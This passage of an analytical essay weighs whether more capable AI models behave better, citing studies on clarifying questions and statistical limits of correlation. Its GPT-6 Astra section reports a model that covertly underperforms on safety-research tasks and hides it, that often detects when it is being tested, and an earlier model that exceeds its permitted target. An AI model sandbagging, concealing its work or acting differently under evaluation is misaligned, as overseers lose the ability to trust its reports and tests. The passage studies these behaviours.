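People recovered 48% of the tasks in the same kind of test, but this isn't directly comparable with the 22–32% because the human study used only five shopping items and the users began with more concrete requests. Under those conditions, the median model recovered about 25% of the tasks and the best model 37%. With only 50 human sessions, people's 11-point lead over the best model could easily be chance, though their lead over the median model is less likely to be.

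People did better than the models mainly because they asked better questions. When Dai and colleagues gave the models the conversations people had conducted, the median model's success rate rose to 49.5%. Some models hardly asked anything, and GPT-5.4 typically committed within one or two turns. The researchers had turned the models' reasoning off or down to its lowest setting, so the results may understate what the models could do.

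Dai and colleagues tested whether this skill was just general capability by analysing why some models ranked the correct task higher than others. Capability explained 43% of the variance between models in professional work and 50% in coding. In each domain, a further 39% came from consistent differences that capability did not explain. This component was statistically significant for coding (p = 0.017) but narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for professional work (p = 0.055). Fourteen models is also a small sample for dividing up variance. In shopping, all 14 models were about equally good at the underlying tasks but differed greatly in how well they found out what the user wanted.

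These results support the middle answer for identification, that capability helps but is not enough. Part of what is missing may be a habit of asking before acting, which developers can train. Reinforcement learning raised one small model's success rate in shopping from 15% to 24% and cut the share of cases in which it was confidently wrong from 53% to 19%.

But an assistant can be very good at inferring what people want without valuing it, as con artists often are. The test doesn't measure whether the assistant would help once it knew the task, and the assistant never has to give up anything for the user. A parent's request for a toy also leaves out most of what the parent values, such as the child's safety, which a good assistant should respect anyway.

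### GPT-6 Astra

A new model can behave better than its predecessor in one way and worse in another. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported testing whether models would go beyond the target they had permission to work on when given a difficult or impossible task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI also said in its safety overview that Astra was less likely overall to violate security and safety restrictions.

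*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, which OpenAI published in November, reported that Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. On matched coding tasks, Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was framed as safety research and about 16% when framed as capabilities research. GPT-5.6 Sol had shown essentially no gap. Because the tasks were matched, the difference probably reflects Astra's tendencies rather than its abilities.

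OpenAI linked the drop to Astra's ethical doubts about the work, and said that openly refusing many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, would arguably have been right. Astra may have acted on something like a value, but in a way that misled the people it worked for. A score for "good behaviour" would have to count the doubts and the concealment separately.

The gap grew during reinforcement learning, though OpenAI did not find the exact cause. In OpenAI's midtraining study, however, reasoning training had improved most chat scores. Training that makes models more capable can evidently improve or worsen their behaviour, depending on the model, the training tasks and which behaviour researchers measure.

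Astra also makes all such measurements harder to trust. The news site Transformer reports that Astra often detects when it is being tested, and that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, concluded that this limited the usefulness of its tests. If more capable models are better at detecting tests, their scores for good behaviour could rise with capability even if their behaviour in ordinary use did not improve.

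### What correlations cannot show

Companies decide how much safety training to do, and those that build the most capable models may also do more of it. Suppose a model's behaviour B depends on its capability C and its safety training S,

B = aC + bS,

and that safety training tends to increase with capability, so that S = kC plus differences unrelated to C. Across models, each extra unit of capability then goes with a change in behaviour of

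a + bk.

Suppose capability by itself makes behaviour worse (a = −2), safety training improves it (b = 1), and companies add two units of safety training per unit of capability (k = 2). The two effects then cancel, and average behaviour doesn't change with capability. Capability would look harmless only because companies were offsetting its effect. With k = 3, more capable models would behave better on average, but if a company stopped its safety training, its models would behave worse as they became more capable. Controlling for safety training would help, but companies rarely publish enough about it.

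Wang and colleagues' 40 models are also not independent, because they came from only 12 organisations, and models from the same organisation often share data, methods and staff. A standard correction for averages, which is only a rough guide for correlations, divides the number of models by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the average number of models per organisation and r measures how alike models from the same organisation are. With m = 3.3 and r = 0.5, the 40 models carry about as much information as 19 independent ones.

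A correlation near zero can also hide a strong nonlinear relationship. If five models in order of capability scored 80, 60, 50, 60 and 80 for good behaviour, the correlation would be exactly zero, even though capability predicted behaviour well. A similar pattern could occur if weak models were too limited to misbehave, stronger ones misbehaved, and the strongest understood what people wanted.

Even if capability and good behaviour were truly unrelated, that would not prove that learning values and general intelligence need different inductive biases. Two shopping programs with the same bias would buy different eggs if only one of them had seen receipts from weeks when free-range eggs cost more. Across many such programs, differences in data could leave arithmetic skill uncorrelated with buying the right eggs. Data could also produce a positive correlation, if companies gave their most capable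 models better examples of good behaviour. To isolate the effect of inductive bias, researchers would have to train learners with different biases on the same data, then test what they can do and what they choose to do in situations that the data leave open.
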